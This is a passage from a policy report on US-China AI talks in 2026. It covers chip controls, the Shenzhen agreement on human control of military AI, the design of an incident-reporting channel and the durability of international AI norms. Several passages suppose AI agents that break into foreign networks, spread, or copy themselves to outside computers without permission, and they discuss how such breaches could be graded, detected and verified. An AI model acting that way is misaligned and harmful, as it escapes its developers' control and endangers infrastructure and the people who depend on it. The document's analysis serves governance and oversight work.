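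The export controls left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any chips. The November rule was aimed at this gap. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that the rule covered chips in such data centres abroad and dated it to 16 November. Tseng dates it to 15 November.

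China's commerce ministry later complained that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese AI and interfere with China's normal cooperation with other countries, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reported. But Xi still met Trump three days after the rule's release. At least in the short term, both governments argued about chips without cancelling their talks on safety.

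Keeping the two subjects apart avoids one of the problems at Geneva, but a Chinese official could still reasonably worry that Washington would use incident reports to enforce its next chip rule. A report might reveal how a Chinese company trained its model and where it rented the computers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). According to China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

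The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more definite agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

These promises differ a great deal. An army could not use a drone that picks its own targets if a human must take part in every military decision, but if only the launch of a major operation needs a human, a general could order the attack and let the drones choose whom to kill. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after two seconds has taken part in the decision.

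VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the military agreement. The agreement covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented publicly because the details come from one American official. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents, which would make it harder to give humans time to think.

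APEC was an unlikely place for stronger commitments. Its leaders had adopted an AI initiative in South Korea a year earlier, but it was mostly about innovation, skills and infrastructure. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and repeated his opposition to global regulation, though he also said "we have to be careful".

### Did the November round take place?

The next round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said that officials had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person.

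It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead on that date, and neither government appears to have announced a result. They may have met and kept the results private, which would be normal for early talks on a sensitive subject, or they may have postponed the meeting, as they did in the summer. There is no public evidence that the November round produced an agreement or brought the channel into use.

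A few days before the summit, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the warning mechanism was not yet operational and that communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can work when those officials are available and on good terms, but responding to an accident in the middle of the night requires a duty officer who knows whom to call.

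### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent enters the control system of a Chinese port and the cranes stop. Christopher LaRoche observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A phone line would help only if American officials already knew about the agent.

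Neither country's existing reporting rules ensure that its officials would know about an AI incident involving both countries. California requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but to a state emergency office that has no role in relations with Beijing. In China, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this duty falls mainly on the organisation whose network is affected, which may not know that a foreign developer's AI agent is responsible.

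The Medicare case shows how much depends on the developer. OpenAI told Australia about the breach at least 29 days after its security team had recorded it. A government channel with a strict reporting duty could have removed most of that delay, but it could not have helped in the weeks before the team recorded the breach unless OpenAI had been watching its agents more closely.

The two governments also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they use the channel. Paul Triolo suggested a low threshold, unauthorised access by an agent, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold could fill the channel with minor cases, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. But if the threshold is high, officials might wait for proof of serious harm while an agent is still spreading.

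One solution would be to grade incidents, so that the governments could share minor cases without treating each one as an emergency. For example:

| Grade | What happened | Who hears of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An agent entered a foreign company's server, did no damage and has stopped | Technical staff, in a monthly list |
| Serious | An agent disrupted a hospital, port or bank, or is still active in a foreign network | Technical staff and security officials, within hours |
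| Critical | An agent entered systems connected with nuclear weapons, or its developer cannot stop it | Both leaders, immediately |

Deadlines should also be shortest for agents that are still active. In an extreme case, the number of networks an agent had entered might double every day. It would grow fourfold in two days and more than 32,000-fold in 15. A monthly list would come too late to help stop such an agent, though it would be fine for incidents that had ended.

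The staff at each end would have to understand the technology. Triolo told VOA that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A treasury official could pass on a warning that an agent had entered a port, but an engineer could ask whether it had copied itself, which login details it had used and whether cutting the connection would stop it. Engineers who had already discussed small incidents would also find it easier to judge whether a warning was honest.

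The hardest part of sharing warnings is protecting secrets. A useful warning identifies the flaw that let the agent in, but the receiving government could pass that information to its own hackers. Americans have reason to worry about this because China has required makers of network products since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within two days. Chinese officials have similar reasons to distrust American intelligence agencies. The sender could reduce the danger by first explaining how to isolate the affected system, and sending the full technical details only once the software's maker has a fix ready.

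A warning would still reveal what the sender's agents can do, and perhaps how well the sender can track them. Each government therefore has to decide that avoiding a mistaken conflict is worth giving its rival this information. The 1963 hotline avoided this problem because it left both leaders free to choose what to say, while the 1986 nuclear accident convention listed what a state had to report. An AI channel with no required reports would be easier to agree on, but it would give less protection against a government that preferred to stay silent.

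An incident channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withdrawn military contact when relations are bad. An incident channel would be much more useful if technical staff tested it regularly and had orders to answer it during a political quarrel.

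### Would shared terms help?

Several Chinese experts want the two countries to agree on basic terms before they write detailed rules. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so an American may hear a proposal on preventing accidents when the speaker also means protection from foreign interference.

CICIR's May essay treated AI as one of several technologies that the two countries had to manage under the broad idea of "constructive strategic stability". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was more practical, recommending discussions of terminology and risk frameworks alongside technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack.

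玉渊谭天, or Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went into more detail after the September summit. It cited a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team and described work on three subjects that the November round could take up:

1. The two sides would classify and grade AI risks, and decide what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control.
2. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report.
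3. They would place AI in a wider framework of exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for other countries.

The account argued that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks were changing. This fits with Bessent's plan to share testing methods. The second point is stricter than anything the American government has publicly proposed, because it includes consequences for not reporting. But the account is not an official statement of China's position, and the Chinese government may not want such a rule applied to its own companies.

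Agreeing on terms would also help China limit American influence. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also worried that governments could use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. An American negotiator might instead fear that a broad list of shared risks would include the "technological barriers" that China wants removed.

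The United States and China should not wait for a complete shared vocabulary before starting the channel for reporting AI incidents. They could argue for years over what AI security means, but they could agree much sooner that an AI agent disrupting a foreign hospital is a serious incident. They could then use the cases they report to improve the definitions. Unofficial dialogues can do some of the preparation, as the Brookings and Tsinghua group has with its work on a joint glossary.

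### Is this about the most the relationship allows?

Chris McGuire, the former American security official, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. As long as China believes it can catch up, it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. On this view, dialogue can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, but it will not lead to restraint.

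The record since 2023 mostly supports him. The two countries have agreed not to do things that neither much wanted to do, such as letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, and to do things that required little of them, such as talking. Chan likewise considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This is not only an American view, as Xiao also called a sweeping framework unrealistic.

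Others see room for the cooperation to grow, though from a low starting point. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants the governments to start by explaining how they see the risks of advanced AI and what each can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for Caixin, wants the two governments to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go further than warnings because they could delay a product.

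Cooperation may not have to wait for the US federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try it first while Washington moved more slowly. California already regulates many of the leading American developers, so it could compare testing rules with Chinese experts, but it could not promise that the American military would answer a call from Beijing.

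The size of the American lead could help or hinder the talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve them. If Chinese models caught up, Trump might become less willing to share anything, or both governments might decide that neither could win safely. McGuire's argument describes the present balance better than it predicts how the two governments would respond to a serious accident.

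The slow pace is a better reason for doubt than the lack of a treaty. The Woodside agreement took six months to lead to a meeting, and the Beijing agreement took four. At that pace, the incident channel would start working between late January and late March 2027, though a working channel is harder to set up than a meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could put the military agreement in writing there and name the offices that will send and receive warnings, without either country giving up chips or models.

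## What makes an international AI norm hold?

A norm holds when states keep to it even when breaking it would benefit them. Few AI norms have faced that test, because most are less than ten years old. Large majorities at the United Nations have voted for human control of nuclear weapons and for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The states with the most at stake have usually voted against or abstained, though some of them follow parts of the rules anyway.

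### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink, whose definition of a norm appeared in the first section, describe a life cycle with three stages:

1. **Emergence.** People who think a practice is wrong try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw wounded soldiers left to die after the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.
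2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow because they want to be seen as respectable, even if few people at home are asking for it.
3. **Internalisation.** Officials, lawyers and soldiers take the norm for granted. Hardly any government now debates whether women should vote.

The tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade comes when roughly a third of states have adopted it, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members today. Which states adopt it also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A landmine ban, for example, would achieve little if no country that made or used mines joined. About 60 states backed such a ban by the middle of 1997, and 122 signed it that December. Many other norms never reach the tipping point.

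### Human control over nuclear weapons

No government openly argues that a computer should decide to launch nuclear weapons, but governments have promised different things:

- The Lima statement by the United States and China covers only the decision to use the weapons.
- France and Britain promise human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. This would include judging whether a radar signal is a missile.
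- The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear forces and communicating with them.

The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI in these systems will never start a decision to use the weapons on its own. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

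*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, collects several states' objections to the text. The three Western powers complained that it ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China made a similar argument. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan said the text overlooked other nuclear risks of AI and differences in how states run their forces.

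Britain and France voted against a demand that resembles their own policy, so they seem to object mainly to other states making the demand, or to its breadth. By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, far more than a third of states support the resolution, but none of the critical ones do. The narrow rule about launching is still stronger than the vote suggests. Leaders have selfish reasons to keep it, since a machine's mistake could bring retaliation on their own countries. In December 2024, the US Congress wrote into law the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

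The systems that inform the decision are more worrying. RSIS points out that developers have little data to train or test such AI. Suppose a warning system checks for missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every 100,000 checks. It would raise about five false alarms a year. Since real attacks are extremely rare, an officer who believed the alarms would almost always be wrong.

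States without nuclear weapons continue to call for full human control over them. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in early December that 75 states had done so at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### Responsible military use

A much broader norm is that armed forces should use AI responsibly. The United States launched a political declaration on this in 2023. Under it, endorsing states should use military AI in line with international law, train the people who operate it, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one left it out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

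The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states including the United States and China signed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Support for the norm had come close to the tipping point, but in February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its text, and both the United States and China declined.

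Support for AI norms looks stronger in UN votes because the resolutions require less of states. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5. The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and challenges and arranged a three-day meeting. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing this one, saying it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

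The second stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model, the norm cascade, has a weakness. It relies on governments wanting other governments' approval, and the Trump administration treats its refusal of global AI rules as an achievement.

The meeting, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has since opened a centre on AI and peace, with money from all five major nuclear powers. In October, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that UNIDIR was about to launch a forum on military AI and was working on voluntary guidelines for the companies that build it. The United States will therefore help pay for research on a norm that it votes against, which leaves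 some room for agreement on technical standards.

### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action. Navies have used simple versions, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, since the 1980s, which is why few governments want to ban every weapon that fits the description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict the rest.

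States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the treaty's November 2026 review conference to open negotiations on rules. According to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 states supported this, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

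The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. Members could adopt a binding protocol or settle for guidelines, and a single state can block either in 2028.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, recalling that 163 states had voted in the UN's disarmament committee a month earlier to call for negotiations. When the committee first acted on the subject in 2023, it asked only for a report, according to Arms Control Today.

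About 84% of states want negotiations, but a few critical ones can stop them. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In 1996, its members agreed only to weak limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a stronger treaty, and they finished it within 14 months. A treaty on autonomous weapons written this way would leave out the countries most likely to build them. Its supporters would have to hope that banks, arms makers and allies would become reluctant to deal in weapons that most of the world had banned.

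Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons may not have long to win agreement. Activists say some conflicts already involve drones that can strike without an operator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Once many armies depend on such drones, more governments will have a reason to vote against limits.

### A binding convention with large exemptions

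The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. It is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding, although it binds only those that ratify it.

Parties to the convention must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention or choose other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research is mostly exempt, unless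 testing could interfere with human rights.

American negotiators pressed to let each party choose how the convention would apply to companies. Supporters argued that this flexibility let countries with very different laws sign the same text, while human rights groups objected that governments could exempt the most powerful developers. Parties will report to a regular conference, which cannot punish them.

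The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. More than a year after it opened for signature, too few had done so. Even in force, it would do more to protect people from their own governments than countries from each other's accidents.

| Norm | Latest support | Who is missing | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launch | 118 votes in 2025 | All nuclear-armed states, though several state the rule themselves | Close to habit for the launch decision, still emerging for warning systems |
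| Responsible military use | 35 endorsements in A Coruña, 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Came near the tipping point, then slipped back |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | 163 states for negotiations in 2026 | United States, Russia, Israel | Past a third of states, but blocked |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly European signatories, with a few others | China, Russia | Emerging |

### What a red line has to specify

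In September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, with strong means of enforcing them. The call left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves. By late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

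"No AI system should copy itself without permission" sounds clear, but a government that suspected a breach would soon need answers to several questions:

- **Who has the duty?** An AI system cannot sign an agreement, so the rule has to bind its developer and the government that supervises the developer.
- **Which act counts?** A routine backup should be allowed, while an agent that installs itself on a stranger's server should not. Starting a second copy on the developer's own computers could be either.
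- **Do accidents count?** If so, a careful state may break the rule through bad luck. If not, a careless one can call everything an accident. A rule could treat an escape as a breach only if the developer had skipped required precautions or failed to report it.
- **What evidence is enough, and who judges it?** Computer logs are useful only if the developer has kept them and someone else can read them.
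- **What happens next?** The developer might have to shut the model down within hours, for example, and show investigators its records.

A measurable norm might bar companies from releasing a model that copies itself to an outside computer in 1% or more of the runs in an agreed test. Suppose testers do 300 runs and see no copying. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be only about 5%, so the model has probably met the standard. But a model that copies itself once in 1,000 runs would have a 74% chance of showing no copying in the same test. At that rate, it would copy itself about 1,000 times in a million real uses. The norm would therefore need monitoring after release as well as a test before it.

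Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This ban is easier to define because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making them by any method. In September 2025, Trump promised to lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. A new agreement would be most useful if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help with pathogens, and to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. A state could show that it had carried out both duties.

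### What outsiders could verify

Verification methods differ in how much they can show and how many secrets they give away.

| Method | Possible today | Needs more research | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Recording who first buys each advanced chip | Tamper-proof evidence of where the chip is now | How much computing power each owner has |
| Data-centre inspection | Finding large sites by satellite, and counting chips on a visit | Telling a banned training run from ordinary work | Locations, layout and equipment |
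| Training records | Keeping logs of how a model was trained | Checking that the logs are complete without copying the model | Methods, data and perhaps the weights |
| Model tests | Testing a model that the developer provides | Tests the model cannot recognise, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | The model's strengths, weaknesses and dangerous knowledge |

Chip records are the most advanced of these because so few companies make the chips, but resale and smuggling weaken them. One remedy is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. Nvidia has built optional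 software that estimates location this way. Engineers still have to stop owners from copying a chip's digital identity to another machine.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on, so that inspectors could find out what the chips are doing. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was true. They would also compare the record with the snapshots from a random sample of chips.

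Inspectors can check a small random sample of a state's chips. If the state secretly used 1% of its chips for a banned project, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips, whether the state owned 100,000 chips or 10 million. But this works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody can falsify the snapshots of the weights. Inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust, so that they can check the weights without taking them away. Nobody has yet shown that all this would work between hostile governments.

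Rules based on the size of a training run also become outdated. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and they can improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the size limit, and eventually there would be too many small data centres to watch.

None of these methods would help much with the military norms. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks from outside. An army could record who approved each strike and give the records to investigators after a disputed attack, but it would control the records until then. Nuclear-armed states are even less likely to let foreigners examine their command systems, because any weakness found could help an enemy disable those systems.

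### Other reasons to comply

States often keep agreements because they expect others to respond in kind. Reciprocity works well when each side can see what the other does and no single breach is decisive, as with the American and Soviet navies under the Incidents at Sea agreement. It suits warnings about AI accidents, because other governments may stop warning a government that hides its own. It suits limits on frontier AI less well, because a single secret breach might give one state a lasting lead.

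Domestic law turns a promise to other countries into a duty that a state's own officials enforce. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have laws that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists. The EU and California have already written parts of the AI companies' Seoul commitments into law. The American law on nuclear decisions shows that a legislature can adopt a norm at home while the country's diplomats vote against it abroad. But a later government can repeal a law or stop enforcing it.

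Publicity deters breaches only if someone discovers them and the offender cares about being exposed. OpenAI apologised in Australia because it wants governments and customers to trust it. A military power at war may care much less, and if it considers its conduct justified, it may not try to hide it. Campaigners have for years named the United States and Russia as obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and neither has hidden its position.

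Trade penalties can be effective. In 2015, while Washington was preparing sanctions, China agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer such intrusions, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. For AI, the United States and its allies can apply strong pressure through their control of advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

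Countries that control exports of advanced chips currently use those controls to preserve their lead in AI. A Chinese company cannot get the best chips by publishing a safety framework or reporting its accidents, so the controls give it no reason to do either. A penalty can enforce a norm only if it ends when the offender complies. Chip controls also cannot restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, so other countries would need to apply a different kind of pressure, such as restricting access to their markets.

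### Are norms without enforcement empty?

Many international promises have failed when they mattered. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not use cyberattacks to damage other countries' essential services in peacetime. The UN General Assembly endorsed their report that December, the same month that hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

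Nuclear testing is a better case for norms. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 but has never come into force, because several states that must ratify it have not. Yet between 1998 and 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. Most of the more than 300 monitoring stations planned to detect tests have been running for years, so a state cannot expect to set off a sizeable bomb unnoticed. The United States gave up little by stopping, since it had already done over 1,000 tests and could rely on computer simulations, but India and Pakistan also stopped after only a handful.

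The norm against landmines spread to most of the world but weakened where governments thought they might soon need the weapon. Members of the treaty banning landmines have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the United States, which never joined, used almost none after 1991. But in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine, and by February 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

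An AI norm without penalties is most likely to hold if states can see breaches and lose little by complying. States would lose little by accepting a duty to warn each other about escaped AI agents, but they will need much better monitoring to notice when someone breaks it. It is hard to check whether a state keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches, but leaders want to do so anyway. Breaches of a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to see, and states could lose a lot by complying. The pressure to break the ban will be greatest in a war where the enemy is jamming the radio links between drones and their operators, because an army that complies may then lose the use of its drones.
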